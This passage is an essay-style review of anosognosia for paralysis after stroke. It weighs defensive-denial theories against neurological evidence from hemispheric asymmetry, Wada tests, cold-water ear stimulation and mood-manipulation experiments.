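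Later research offers little direct evidence. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite a finding that delusional ideas after an acute right-hemisphere stroke were unrelated to the patient's psychiatric history. That counts against a general vulnerability, but a perfectionist who hates being ill may have no psychiatric history. Terneusen and colleagues measured defence mechanisms only years after the injury, so one can't infer from their study what the patients were like before it. For a proper test, researchers would need to give personality questionnaires to people at high risk of stroke and then follow them over time. The sample would need to be large, since most participants would never have a stroke and most of those who did would not develop anosognosia.

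The evidence for the first premise, that denial is protective, is mixed. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that stroke patients who overestimated their performance did better on measures of mood and quality of life. They also report that depression was equally common in patients with and without anosognosia, and that patients who are unaware of their disability may still become sad. A defender of the theory could say that the anosognosic patients would have been even more depressed if they had known about their disability. That may be true, but if the theory is compatible with equal rates of depression, then lower rates should be only weak evidence for it.

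Like Goldstein, Prigatano saw many patients become upset as they discovered their limits. One of his patients, a 37-year-old woman with a severe memory disorder, smiled and said her memory was fine, then became anxious and angry when he pressed her. He thought this reflected more than impaired self-awareness. He may have been right, but she probably couldn't remember most of the times her memory had failed, and it is infuriating to be told about failures one can't remember.

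Weinstein and his co-authors give examples for the third premise. A woman who denied that surgeons had opened her skull complained of "sawing and hammering" on her head. A soldier with a breathing tube in his windpipe said that he had been a vocalist in a 17-piece band. The woman's remark is quite good evidence that some trace of the operation, or of what people had told her about it, had reached her. The soldier's story is harder to judge, because an interpreter who already knows the disability can connect it to almost any story. For instance, a story about an intelligence officer preparing a court-martial could be linked to a reading or writing disability, because the work involves both.

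One could test this by asking judges to match ten such stories to a list of the ten patients' disabilities. Guessing would produce one correct match on average, so six or seven would suggest that the stories contain information about the disabilities. This still wouldn't establish a motive, because a patient with damaged memory may put together a story from whatever is on their mind.

Another of the chapter's arguments for hidden awareness is that patients aren't delusional about healthy parts of the body. But a deficit explanation predicts this too, because if false beliefs about an arm begin with abnormal signals from that arm, there's no reason to expect them about the other one. The chapter also reports that denial of physical disability usually clears within weeks, while denial of memory loss can last for months or years. It isn't obvious that losing some memory is more painful to admit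 than losing the use of an arm. A deficit could explain the difference, because a patient can see her arm every day but needs her memory to keep track of how often it fails.

Some denials are fairly reasonable given the information the patient has. In its discussion of memory loss after head injuries, the chapter mentions a soldier wounded in Korea who refused the Purple Heart, the American medal for the wounded, because he said he would know if he had a wound. He had no memory of the event, so he relied on an assumption that is correct for nearly everybody.

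Denial may protect patients without being caused by a need for protection. After a severe head injury, patients usually never recover their memory of the moments before they lost consciousness. This spares them what may have been the most frightening moments of their lives, but the usual explanation is that the injured brain failed to store them. Anosognosia could likewise spare patients distress by accident. To show that a need for protection causes it, researchers would want to see denial increase when the truth becomes more painful and decrease when it becomes easier to bear, in patients whose brains have not changed. The supply officer's new story about shooting a man, one day after his disappointment, is the right kind of observation, but it is a single case that his doctors interpreted afterwards.

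### Denial in heart disease and cancer

*Practical psychiatry in medicine part 3* (1977) describes defensive denial as a sequence in which the patient perceives the symptoms, the perception causes anxiety, and denial wards off the anxiety. It adds that the same sequence occurs in illnesses that do not affect the brain. These illnesses are a useful comparison because a man with crushing chest pain certainly feels it, whereas it is disputed whether patients with anosognosia perceive their symptoms.

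Covino, Stern and Stern (2011), in *Denial of Cardiac Illness*, describe Mr A, a fit 50-year-old who developed chest pain while driving home from a ski trip. His wife took the wheel and drove him to hospital, where an electrocardiogram showed a large heart attack. Mr A said that he was fit and could not be having one. He refused to change into a hospital gown, although he did let the doctors reopen his artery while he wore his street clothes. Over three days in the cardiac unit his denial lessened and his anxiety grew, which is what one would expect if the denial had been holding the anxiety off. (It is also what one would expect if he had gradually come to believe his doctors.)

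Researchers have measured this kind of denial in several ways. In the 1960s, Thomas Hackett and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital sorted cardiac patients into three grades of denial. "Major" deniers said emphatically that they had felt no fear at any time in hospital, "partial" deniers said so at first but later admitted to some apprehension, and "minimal" deniers readily admitted they were frightened. Hackett and Ned Cassem then developed a 31-item scale, which has been the most widely used scale for denial in medical patients. Critics have pointed out that some of its items concern past behaviour rather than the present illness, and that Hackett and Cassem didn't report whether the items agree with one another. A later scale by Levine and colleagues concentrates on the present illness and uses an interview to rate 24 categories on seven-point scales.

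Maggie Watson and colleagues asked breast cancer patients four questions: whether they understood why they had had their operation, whether they had asked the staff about it, how far they had discussed it with family or friends, and how they saw the future. Raters independently scored the taped answers. A woman who understands her diagnosis but prefers not to talk about it might be rated as somewhat in denial.

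These definitions matter for judging the benefits of denial. If a patient counts as a major denier because he says he felt no fear, the finding that major deniers report less fear is true almost by definition. Some researchers have likewise measured denial by how long a patient delayed seeking care, which would make it circular to conclude that denial causes delay. The studies of delay that Covino and colleagues cite avoid this problem by using questionnaires. Among patients with acute heart trouble, those with high denial scores took longer to reach hospital, arriving more than 130 minutes after the pain began. Patients who denied a first heart attack also came in later and were less willing to join a rehabilitation programme afterwards.

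Denial may still help briefly once the patient is in hospital and others are caring for him. Covino and colleagues suggest that it can reduce anxiety and the release of stress hormones at first, but may later lead patients to avoid exercise and other healthy habits. Langer and Bogousslavsky likewise report that denial helps cardiac patients during acute recovery and harms them later. They also cite one study's conclusion, based on patients with stroke, heart disease and lung cancer, that effective denial protects seriously ill people from frustration and despair.

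A stronger claim is that denial helps people survive. *Denial and affirmation in illness and health* (Beisser, 1979) discusses research in which patients with life-threatening illnesses were more likely to survive if they used denial. Beisser argued that a positive view of health, which researchers had not examined separately, might explain those results at least as well. A patient who says "I'm going to be fine" may be refusing to think about his illness, or he may have thought about it and feel hopeful. He may also be less ill than the others, which would make him both more cheerful and more likely to live.

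Cases like Mr A's show that people can resist a frightening diagnosis without any brain damage, so it is plausible that some stroke patients do so too. But Mr A could not see his coronary arteries. He had pain, which has many possible causes, and he rejected what doctors inferred from a machine's readings. A woman who says she has just clapped when she hasn't is wrong about what happened in front of her a moment ago. Fear may well make someone reject a diagnosis, but nothing in the cardiac studies suggests that it can make an otherwise clear-headed person report a movement that didn't take place.

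### Denial in the first days after a stroke

Stroke patients can have both anosognosia and ordinary denial, so researchers can check whether the two tend to occur together. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that behavioural denial, meaning denial that shows in how a patient acts, was independent of anosognosia in patients with acute stroke. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 30 have anosognosia and 40 show behavioural denial. If the two are independent, about 12 patients will have both, and the other 18 patients with anosognosia will show no behavioural denial. If anosognosia were just a severe form of ordinary denial, the overlap should be much larger.

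The patients in behavioural denial felt less fear at the time but more often became depressed later. This looks like a defence that postpones distress, and it resembles the cardiac pattern of early benefit and later harm. Something like defensive denial probably does occur after a stroke, but it doesn't seem to be what makes most anosognosic patients unaware of their paralysis. A psychodynamic theorist could reply that an unconscious defence need not show in behaviour, and that the patients who defend themselves most successfully may look calm. The finding can't exclude that, but it means ordinary denial after a stroke gives little support to the idea that anosognosia is a defence.

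## Neurological evidence against a purely motivational explanation

Babinski asked whether anosognosia might be specific to damage in the right hemisphere, and most later studies have found it more often after damage on that side. If patients denied their paralysis only because the truth was too painful, the side of the damage shouldn't matter, because a stroke in the left hemisphere paralyses the right side of the body, which should be at least as upsetting.

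*Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* gives published rates of 13 to 58 per cent after right-hemisphere damage and 3.6 to 50 per cent after left-hemisphere damage. The ranges overlap widely, but they mix studies that used different tests at different times after the stroke, and the 50 per cent comes from a study with only eight left-hemisphere patients. Comparing the two sides within one study is fairer. Cutting (1978), Starkstein and colleagues (1992) and Marcel and colleagues (2004) all examined both groups, and each found a higher rate after right-hemisphere damage, according to the review and to Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*.

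| Study | Anosognosic after right-hemisphere damage | Anosognosic after left-hemisphere damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 58% | 14% (3 of 22) |
| Starkstein and colleagues | 32% | 16% (3 of 19) |
| Marcel and colleagues | 29% (12 of 42) | 9% (2 of 22) |

Aphasia, the loss of language, could cause researchers to miss cases of unawareness in patients with left-hemisphere damage. It often follows a left-hemisphere stroke and makes interviews difficult or impossible. In the 25 studies the review covers, 145 of 640 left-hemisphere patients were not tested, mostly for this reason.

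Cocchini and colleagues (2009) examined this possibility in 42 left-hemisphere patients. They could interview only 20 of them, and the interview identified two as anosognosic. They could assess 30 patients with the Visual Analogue Test, which uses drawings and requires very little language, and 12 of those (40 per cent) were unaware of their deficits.

This shows that anosognosia after left-hemisphere damage is more common than interviews suggest, but not that it is as common as after right-hemisphere damage. If the 30 patients included the 20 whom the researchers had interviewed, only ten were new. Then either all ten were unaware, or the drawings also identified some people who had seemed aware in the interview. The second seems more likely, and such a sensitive test would probably also detect more cases after right-hemisphere strokes.

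Cutting's study gives an idea of how many cases of anosognosia would have to be missed because of aphasia for the rate to be the same after left- and right-hemisphere damage. He excluded 30 of his 52 left-hemisphere patients because of language problems, and found three who were unaware of their paralysis among those he could test. To match the 58 per cent rate he found in right-hemisphere patients, about 30 of the 52 would have to be unaware, including about 27 of the 30 he excluded. That is possible, but a rate of 90 per cent is far higher than anyone has found in a group of stroke patients.

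The true difference may be larger than it looks, because some people have the usual roles of the hemispheres reversed. Baier and colleagues (2014) described a right-handed woman who denied her paralysis after a large left-hemisphere stroke but could still speak normally. Brain scans showed that she used her right hemisphere for language. But reversal is more common in left-handed people, and Pedersen and colleagues found that 95 per cent of left-hemisphere patients were right-handed, whether or not they had anosognosia. Reversal therefore probably doesn't explain most of the left-hemisphere cases.

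### Putting one hemisphere to sleep

Before surgeons remove part of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, they need to know which hemisphere the patient uses for language. They can find out with the Wada test, which puts one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes. As *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation* describes it, a doctor passes a thin tube through an artery in the groin to the carotid artery, which supplies one side of the brain. The doctor then injects 75 to 125 milligrams of the barbiturate sodium amobarbital over 5 to 10 seconds, which paralyses the opposite side of the body. In *A voxel‐based asymmetry study*, patients hold both arms above their heads, and the examiner begins testing when one arm sinks.

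The test is useful for studying anosognosia because doctors can anaesthetise each hemisphere in turn in the same person, whose personality and fears stay the same. When Gilmore and colleagues (1992) did this with eight patients, all of them could recall their weakness after anaesthesia of the left hemisphere, and none could after anaesthesia of the right. A purely motivational theory would have to explain why all eight could acknowledge a paralysed right arm but not a paralysed left one.

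Later studies by Adair, Lu, Durkin, Dywan and their colleagues found smaller differences, and one found none. The figures below come from the review of left-hemisphere cases and, for Adair's study, from Van Ness, Agostini and colleagues (2002), *Anosognosia during the intracarotid amobarbital (Wada) test is unrelated to memory score*.

| Study | Unaware, or no recall of the weakness: right hemisphere asleep | Left hemisphere asleep |
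|---|---|---|
| Gilmore and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Adair and colleagues | 97% | 48% |
| Lu and colleagues | 80% | 59% |
| Durkin and colleagues | 94% | 86% |
| Dywan and colleagues | 66% | 66% |

Van Ness and colleagues also found no significant difference between the hemispheres. They gave 152 injections to 75 right-handed patients with epilepsy and waited until the drug had worn off before asking about weakness. On 133 of the 140 occasions when they asked, the patient remembered no weakness. Five of the seven exceptions followed anaesthesia of the left hemisphere. Because patients so rarely remembered weakness on either side, a difference between the sides would have been hard to detect. Van Ness and colleagues suspect that the choice of drug matters, because Gilmore and Adair had used a different barbiturate, methohexital.

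Asking patients about their paralysis after the anaesthetic wears off creates another problem, because a patient who says that her arm was fine may have known at the time that it was paralysed and then forgotten. But after an injection on the language side, patients often can't answer questions until their speech returns. *Dissociation of anosognosia for hemiplegia and aphasia during left-hemisphere anesthesia* (1995), a study of videotapes of 54 patients, found unawareness of paralysis more often after anaesthesia of the right hemisphere than of the left, though it acknowledges that aphasia may distort the left-hemisphere figures.

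When the hemisphere they don't use for language is asleep, patients can talk while the arm is paralysed, so their answers depend less on memory. *Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital inactivation* (Meador, Loring and colleagues, 2000) reports that 88 per cent of 62 patients were unaware of their paralysis during this procedure. The researchers asked the last 32 patients extra questions, and 23 of them thought that both their arms were in the air, although the paralysed one was lying on the table. Yet 31 per cent pointed to the arm's correct position. In the whole group, 82 per cent failed at some point to recognise their own hand, and they always took it for somebody else's.

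A defence against distress is a poor explanation for this unawareness of paralysis. The patients know that they are having a medical test, and the paralysis wears off within minutes. Weinstein and Kahn thought that people who deny their illness have usually been inclined to deny illness all their lives, but it is hard to believe that 88 per cent of people preparing for epilepsy surgery have that kind of personality. The defence would also have to start almost immediately, while half the patient's brain is anaesthetised.

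Fear alone does not readily explain a difference in unawareness between the two sides. Patients may be frightened to lie on an operating table with a limp arm, even when a doctor has explained why it is limp, but they have much the same reason to be frightened whichever side the doctor injects. One could argue that the drug makes fear harder to bear when it is injected on one side than on the other, but the explanation would then no longer be purely motivational.

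Adair (1997), in *Anosognosia*, tested whether patients deny weakness because the left hemisphere, which produces speech, receives no information about the left arm from the anesthetized right hemisphere. The experimenters gave the left hemisphere explicit information about what the arm was doing, but the patients' awareness did not change. This counts against the simplest version of the missing-information explanation. It also matters for clinicians who, like Prigatano, treat the rejection of clear evidence as a sign of psychological denial, because these patients held on to a false belief about an arm they had little reason to deceive themselves about.

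The Wada results don't rule out a role for motives after a stroke. The drug disables much of a hemisphere at once and makes most people unaware of their paralysis, whereas roughly a fifth to a third of patients are unaware in the first days after a right-hemisphere stroke. The exact location of the damage could determine which stroke patients are unaware, but an unwillingness to know could also make a difference among patients whose damage alone doesn't determine whether they are aware.

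### Which deficits patients deny

Babinski's patient who complained of phlebitis was not unusual. Langer and Bogousslavsky mention others who denied their paralysis but readily talked about back pain, or about fatigue and a hernia. These cases count against the idea that the patients are just confused or want to seem perfectly healthy. They count much less against defensive denial, because someone avoiding painful knowledge has no need to deny a hernia and may even find it comforting to discuss a harmless complaint.

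The objection depends on cases where patients acknowledge a deficit at least as upsetting as the one they deny. Gainotti's 2023 review collects five studies that compared awareness of paralysis with awareness of left-sided neglect in the same patients. All five found more unawareness of neglect, or of closely related visual problems, than of paralysis. Jehkonen and colleagues (2000), for example, examined 57 people with acute right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew about their paralysis but not their neglect, and only two showed the reverse. Berti and colleagues (1996) found that 9 of 34 patients were unaware of complete paralysis, while 6 of the 10 whose neglect affected their reading were unaware of that problem.

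The high rate of unawareness for neglect shows that people can fail to notice a serious problem without any motive, but it doesn't explain why the 9 patients in Berti's study denied being paralysed. If patients denied whatever hurt them most, we would expect them to deny paralysis more often than neglect, since most people would surely rather miss words on the left of a page than lose the use of an arm. But people can be unaware of neglect for ordinary reasons. Few have heard of it, and someone who never looks to the left won't see what she has missed there.

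Loss of speech is a better comparison, since nobody needs to have it explained. In the Wada study by Van Ness and colleagues, patients recalled having lost their language after 13 of the 75 injections where the researchers asked about it. They recalled losing half of their field of vision after only 2 of 79 injections, and the paralysis after 7 of 140. These patients were waiting for brain surgery, and losing the ability to speak must be among the worst outcomes they could imagine. They nevertheless remembered it more often than the other two deficits. (The numbers are small, and not being able to answer a doctor's questions is an unusually noticeable failure.)

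The videotape study likewise found that a patient could be aware of one deficit, paralysis or aphasia, and unaware of the other. The study interpreted this as support for a separate awareness mechanism for each function, so that damage to one needn't affect the other. Motivation could still play a role when people admit one serious deficit and deny another, because people dread different things. A pianist might find it easier to accept losing her speech than losing her left hand. But a motivational explanation then requires specifying in advance what a given patient dreads, and researchers have rarely tried to find that out before testing the patient's awareness.

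### Cold water in the ear

A doctor can sometimes reduce the effects of right-hemisphere damage by running cold water into the patient's left ear. Bottini, Gandola and colleagues (2013), in *Caloric vestibular stimulation*, explain that the temperature change creates currents in the balance organ of the inner ear, whose signals reach brain regions that represent the body and the space around it. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* dates the first report of an effect on neglect to 1941. Cold water in the left ear and warm water in the right both work, but only temporarily. Brain scans during cold stimulation of the left ear show activity in the right hemisphere.

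The same procedure can make anosognosia disappear. Ronchi and colleagues (2013) treated G. B., an ambidextrous patient with a large left-hemisphere lesion and complete paralysis on the right side. Before the stimulation, G. B. scored 3 on Bisiach's scale, the worst possible score. Afterwards G. B. scored 0, the best, and the improvement lasted two days.

If cold water in the ear makes a patient acknowledge a paralysis that she denied a few minutes earlier, her denial must have depended on the state of her brain, because the water gives her no comfort and no new reason to accept bad news. This does not show that her wishes played no part in the denial.

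That conclusion goes too far, because a treatment that acts on the brain can also relieve problems that doctors consider psychological. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation as a Treatment for Conversion Disorder* describes a man with conversion disorder, a condition with symptoms such as paralysis that no neurological disease explains. Cold water in his left ear relieved his symptoms immediately, and the relief lasted at least some hours. The report notes that the balance system overlaps with brain circuits involved in emotion. So the water might restore information about the arm or change how the patient feels about the arm.

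Suggestion is another possible explanation. A patient who has just been through an odd and unpleasant procedure may guess that the doctor hopes for a different answer. Treating the other ear in the same way would be a good check, provided the water stimulates the balance organ there. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces Pain and Somatoparaphrenia* reports on a woman whose delusions about her own limb lessened after stimulation of the left ear but not the right. This is not a convincing control, because her right ear was blocked. The water produced none of the usual eye movements there, so it had probably never stimulated the balance organ.

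The effect on anosognosia might come from the effect on neglect, since a patient who begins to attend to her left side may notice the arm there. But neglect can't fully explain anosognosia. Gainotti points to patients with left-sided neglect who still deny their weakness when an examiner shows them the arm on their right, where they can attend to it.

Knowing how patients feel while the water temporarily restores their awareness would help distinguish the two explanations. If a defence had been protecting them, they should become upset as soon as it failed, and the distress should fade when the denial returned. If they had only lacked information, they might be surprised and then sad, like any newly paralysed person. We would learn more from one well-documented reaction of the first kind than from another case of remission.

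### Recovery in the first weeks

Most patients stop denying their paralysis quite soon. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) followed 29 people with right-hemisphere strokes, typically from about a day after the stroke. Within a week, 15 of the 22 patients who could be re-examined (68 per cent) now acknowledged the paralysis. One study in Gainotti's 2023 review found that the rate of anosognosia fell from 44 to 20 per cent over a longer period.

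Some critics of the motivational view doubt that it can explain when denial occurs. On the first day, a patient can reasonably hope that her arm will recover. After weeks of therapy with little progress, she learns how much she may have lost for good. If denial protected her from that knowledge, it should be strongest at that point, but most patients have stopped denying their impairment by then.

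But people often react to bad news with disbelief and then get used to it. Mr A, whose brain was healthy, began to do so in the three days after his heart attack. The overall speed of recovery fits this kind of adjustment about as well as it fits a healing brain.

The details of the 2019 study are harder for a defence theory to explain. The examiners asked patients to grab the examiner's hand with their paralysed hand, or to lift both arms, and then asked whether they had done it. Nine of 29 patients claimed to have moved the paralysed arm in the one-handed task, and 12 of 24 in the two-handed task. When the examiners repeated the tasks on another day with ten patients who had claimed a movement, six gave a different answer. Four of the 15 people who had come to acknowledge their paralysis still said they had moved the arm.

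If the false reports of movement served to keep the patient from knowing that she was paralysed, she would have no use for them once she had admitted the paralysis. In these four people, a mechanism that produces false reports one movement at a time seems more likely, such as a faulty comparison between the intended and the actual movement. They may also have picked up the right answer to the general question from their doctors without quite believing it, which would be the learning effect Beccherle and colleagues describe. The opposite combination was also common. On the one-handed task, 13 of the 29 patients, all anosognosic at the time, admitted that the arm had not moved, so admitting a failure doesn't always lead a patient to give up her general belief that the arm works.

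The study also looked for implicit awareness. When asked to use their left hand, seven patients picked it up with the right or pulled the examiner's hand over to it, as if they knew it needed help. These signs didn't predict who would still be in denial after a week. But the study had only seven persistent cases, so it would have missed all but a very strong connection.

### Choosing a task instead of answering a question

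Ramachandran's patients almost always chose a two-handed task over a one-handed one, even though it meant losing the prize. This choice can indicate what patients believe without requiring them to talk about their deficits. Hartman-Maeir and colleagues (2001) used his method with 17 right-handed people, on average about six weeks after left-hemisphere strokes that left them with complete paralysis. None denied the paralysis in an interview, but four chose tasks as though they could use both hands.

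Defensive denial would lead a patient to refuse to say that she is paralysed while behaving as if she knew it, for instance by never trying to get out of her chair. These four patients did roughly the reverse, saying that they were paralysed and then failing to act on it. A patient might conceivably recite a diagnosis while a defence kept her from taking it seriously. A simpler explanation is that knowing a fact about one's arm and using it to plan an action are partly separate abilities, and that the stroke had damaged the second.

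Four patients are too few to settle much, and people can choose a two-handed task for other reasons. After six weeks of rehabilitation, a patient may have learned to do some of these tasks with one hand, or may want to try. Like Ramachandran's experiment, the result counts against conscious pretence but is weaker evidence about unconscious motives.

### Emotion and the right hemisphere

The difference between the hemispheres might itself involve emotion. Turnbull and Solms suggested that the damage that causes anosognosia affects a system in the right hemisphere that regulates feelings. On their account, a patient without this system can't tolerate the distress of being paralysed, so she denies the paralysis. This would explain why the side of the stroke matters, and the denial would still be motivated.

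In his 2026 editorial, Gainotti thinks that clinical experience supports the proposal. One of his examples is a man whom Allum and colleagues treated by showing him videos of himself. The videos made him more aware of his paralysis, but this distressed him so much that after several sessions he tried to avoid the treatment. His reaction shows that awareness can be very painful for such a patient, but not that pain had kept him unaware. He became distressed after he understood what the videos showed, and many people with no trouble regulating their emotions would also want to stop watching.

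Damage to the right hemisphere could also cause unawareness without any motive, by impairing emotion. Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, describes the emotional system as an emergency system that can interrupt what a person is doing and quickly select a new response. He thinks it may work best in the right hemisphere, away from the slower processes of language in the left. If a stroke damages this system, a patient may see her arm lie still without feeling the urgency that makes most people investigate. This deficit explanation would also fit the patients who know that they are paralysed and don't mind.

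On Turnbull and Solms's view, the patient feels too much distress, while on the alarm view she feels too little. Researchers could distinguish between these views by measuring her bodily reactions, such as sweating or heart rate, when someone mentions the paralysis before she has acknowledged it. Her calm behaviour alone can't distinguish them, because a successful defence against distress would also make her look calm.

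In 2023, Gainotti offered a third explanation that relies less on emotion. He argued that language makes the left hemisphere's work more conscious and deliberate, while the right hemisphere works more automatically. People would therefore tend to be less aware of deficits caused by right-hemisphere damage. He tested this by comparing paralysis with neglect, because directing attention to the left is one of the right hemisphere's most automatic functions. Patients were less aware of neglect, as the theory predicts. But the theory does not easily explain the Wada studies in which most patients also failed to notice or recall being paralyzed while the left hemisphere was anesthetized.

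Whichever of these is right, the asymmetry and the Wada results are strong enough to reject motive as the sole cause of anosognosia. Patients with the same fears react differently depending on which hemisphere stops working, and most people become unaware of a harmless, temporary paralysis when the right hemisphere stops working. The four patients who admitted their paralysis but still reported movements are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The other findings are easier to reconcile with a motive. Cold water might act on emotion as well as perception, denial can fade because people come to terms with bad news, and a wish not to know could help explain why a patient admits one deficit and not another.

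Turnbull and Solms propose a mixed account, in which distress leads a patient to deny her paralysis, but only because her brain is damaged. Researchers could test whether distress contributes anything beyond the damage by comparing patients with very similar damage to see whether those who find the paralysis more threatening are more likely to deny it. Weinstein and Kahn attempted something similar by interviewing relatives, but they couldn't match patients by lesion location, which modern brain scans would make possible.

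## Explanations that combine brain damage with emotion

A patient's awareness of her brain damage may change from one question to the next, even though the damage stays the same. In 2000 Kaplan-Solms and Solms described patients who consistently denied their paralysis, yet briefly acknowledged it and became depressed when psychotherapy turned to loss, often a loss that seemed unrelated to the disability. Marcel and colleagues found that some patients admitted more when the examiner asked about the arm in an emotional, confiding way. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites both observations as reasons to test the role of emotion by experiment, which almost nobody had done.

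Neurologists had one theory about emotion that did not draw on psychoanalysis. Richard Davidson and colleagues proposed that the right frontal lobe handles negative emotions, which make people withdraw, and the left handles positive ones. A stroke on the right would then leave the patient with only positive emotions. Turnbull and Salas (2021), in *The Neuropsychology of Emotion and Emotion Regulation*, point out that this might explain why a patient doesn't worry about her paralysed arm, but not why she insists that it works. It also doesn't explain why some patients with right-sided damage come to hate the paralysed limb, or why some are depressed and anosognosic at once.

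Turnbull and Salas had also found that anosognosic patients could feel negative emotions as strongly as control patients, but tended to direct them at something other than themselves. Weinstein and Kahn had noticed a similar pattern in 1950, in patients who were indifferent to their paralysis but exasperated by trivial disappointments. These findings raise the question of how being upset affects such patients' awareness.

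### Criticism on a word game

Besharati and colleagues tried to change patients' moods without mentioning their arms. Their main experiment tested 16 patients, typically about two weeks after a right-hemisphere stroke that had paralysed their left side. Eight were anosognosic and eight knew they were paralysed.

The patients took the Hayling test. In the easy half, they complete each sentence as fast as they can with a word that fits, such as "school" after "The rich child attended a private …". In the hard half, they must use a word that makes no sense there, such as "banana" after "London is a very busy …". The examiner praised the patients during the easy half and criticised them during the hard half, with remarks like "You are doing poorly so far". These remarks roughly matched the patients' performance, but the researchers had chosen them in advance and they did not reflect the test's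 norms.

Before and after each half, the patients answered seven questions about their strength and movement. The examiner might ask whether the patient could tie a knot, then ask her to do it, then ask whether she had. Each answer received a score from 0 (aware) to 1 (unaware). The questionnaire had four versions so that patients could not learn the right answers.

After the criticism, the anosognosic patients' unawareness fell by 2.55 points out of 7, compared with 0.75 in the controls. (Elsewhere the paper gives the controls' average as 0.5, which fits its other figures better, but the gap is large either way.) Praise produced no improvement. Before the criticism, one woman said she had no weakness anywhere and insisted that she had just clapped. Afterwards, she said that her left arm felt weak and that she didn't think she could move it. She tried to tie a knot and remarked that she couldn't.

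The comparison with the controls is less informative than it looks, because they already knew about their paralysis and had little room to improve. The researchers also excluded one control whose awareness had changed far more than the others', which may have widened the gap between the groups. The difference between criticism and praise in the same anosognosic patients is better evidence. But the Hayling test has a fixed order, so the criticism always came second, when patients had already answered questions about their arms several times. To check whether order explained the difference, the researchers tested two more anosognosic women, aged 82 and 90, with the hard half and the criticism first. They improved by 5 and 3.5 points after the criticism, and their scores after praise did not differ reliably from the controls'. Two patients are very few, but the effects were big, and order alone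 would have produced more improvement after the praise, which came second.

The patients also rated their happiness from 0 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.83 after praise and 2.17 after criticism, and the drop was similar in both groups. The anosognosic patients called themselves happier overall and scored lower on a depression questionnaire, but criticism evidently still hurt them, which counts against the idea that they had lost their negative emotions.

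None of this lasted. On a standard awareness scale one to three days later, the patients scored much as they had before the experiment.

It isn't certain that sadness caused the change in awareness. The hard half of the test made patients fail as well as feel criticised, and no condition used neutral remarks. A person who is repeatedly told she is wrong may also become less sure of everything, including her arm, without feeling any particular emotion. The researchers tested whether criticism changed three further people's awareness of another problem, their distorted drawings. It didn't in the only one with anosognosia. A general loss of confidence should have changed her view of her drawings too, so the result is evidence against that explanation, but it comes from a single patient.

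### Why the result does not favour a defence

Psychodynamic theory could explain criticism either reducing or increasing patients' denial, so neither result would support it. A psychodynamic theorist could say that the criticism broke through the patients' denial. But Besharati and colleagues point out that the theory could just as easily predict the opposite, since someone who defends herself against distress should do so more strongly when she is more distressed. If the criticised patients had claimed they could climb ladders, that would also have looked like a defence.

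Besharati and colleagues don't think a purely cognitive theory explains the result either, because remarks about a word game give a patient no information about her arm. Their brain scan comparisons showed that awareness tended to improve less in patients with damage to the front of the insula (which registers the body's internal state), the putamen (a deep structure involved in learning from errors) and nearby white matter. This evidence is only tentative because the study had so few patients. If the pattern is real, the areas that help a person feel that something is wrong also help her change her mind about it.

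### Distress that the patient cannot manage

Mark Solms and Aikaterini Fotopoulou, who co-wrote the paper, still thought psychological defence played a part. In *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, published the same year, Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms (2014) answered eight historical objections to the idea and concluded that anosognosia involves defence "amongst other things". To explain why the lesion is usually on the right, they drew on Turnbull and Solms's proposal that it damages a right-hemisphere system for regulating emotion. They thought this damage played a key role in at least some patients.

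Emotion regulation covers all the ways people manage their feelings, from leaving a stressful shop to finding a less upsetting way of looking at a problem. Turnbull and Salas distinguish it from producing feelings, which they locate mainly in the upper brain stem, far below the areas that these strokes usually damage. On their account, the stroke leaves the patient able to feel grief but takes away some of her ways of coping with it. Her remaining defences, such as repressing her deficit or explaining it away, are imperfect, so she sometimes feels the sadness, which would account for the sudden tears and the moments of insight.

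The account depends, however, on the right hemisphere regulating emotion. Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms call this right-sided system well established. Seven years later, Turnbull and Salas were more cautious about the specific strategies people use to regulate emotion, writing that research on neurological patients was limited and inconclusive about which hemisphere is involved. They counted only 41 articles published between 1990 and 2016 on emotion regulation after brain damage.

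It is also odd to claim that a patient has lost the ability to regulate her emotions but can still repress an unbearable fact, since repression is a way of regulating emotion. Proponents need to specify which abilities the stroke destroys and which it spares. Perhaps it destroys the effortful ones, such as reinterpreting a situation, and the patient falls back on cruder ones. Researchers could test this reasonable guess by giving patients reinterpretation tasks unrelated to their arms.

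The word game experiment is also hard to reconcile with this account. If patients deny their paralysis because they are already close to their limit, criticism should have made them deny it more. A poor score may have given them something bearable to be sad about, and this sadness may have made the paralysis easier to face, as talking about other losses seemed to do in psychotherapy. But nobody would have predicted this from the theory.

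### A weaker drive to check

The neurologist Patrik Vuilleumier also gives emotion a role, but almost the reverse of this one. When something feels wrong, most people are uneasy until they have looked into it. Someone who reaches for a cup and misses will look at her hand. Vuilleumier suggested that anosognosic patients may lack this unease and so have no urge to investigate an uncertain or surprising signal from the body. Besharati and colleagues summarise his proposal as a reduced emotional drive to respond to errors and revise beliefs, caused by damage to the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the putamen. On his account, anosognosia would be the opposite of obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to check the same thing again and again.

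Turnbull and his colleagues use "motivation" to mean the patient's motive for not knowing, whereas Vuilleumier uses it to mean her drive to find out, which he says is too weak. His account does not require her to dread the truth or to gain from avoiding it, so it combines brain damage with altered emotion but does not involve psychological defence. It resembles Gainotti's suggestion that a stroke can disable an emotional alarm.

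The two accounts make different predictions about how distress affects a patient. If she feels too little alarm, moderate distress from any source should help her, and this is roughly what happened. The effect should also be brief, because the brain damage remains after the distress passes.

A weak drive to check should also affect beliefs that nobody has any reason to protect. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a study in which patients guessed a word from a series of clues. Anosognosic patients held on to wrong guesses when later clues contradicted them. Giving up a wrong guess in a word puzzle isn't painful, so their stubbornness looks like a fault in revising beliefs. The researchers who ran the study concluded that this fault isn't sufficient by itself, but contributes to anosognosia when the patient has also lost movement, position sense or attention.

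### Imprecise signals from the body

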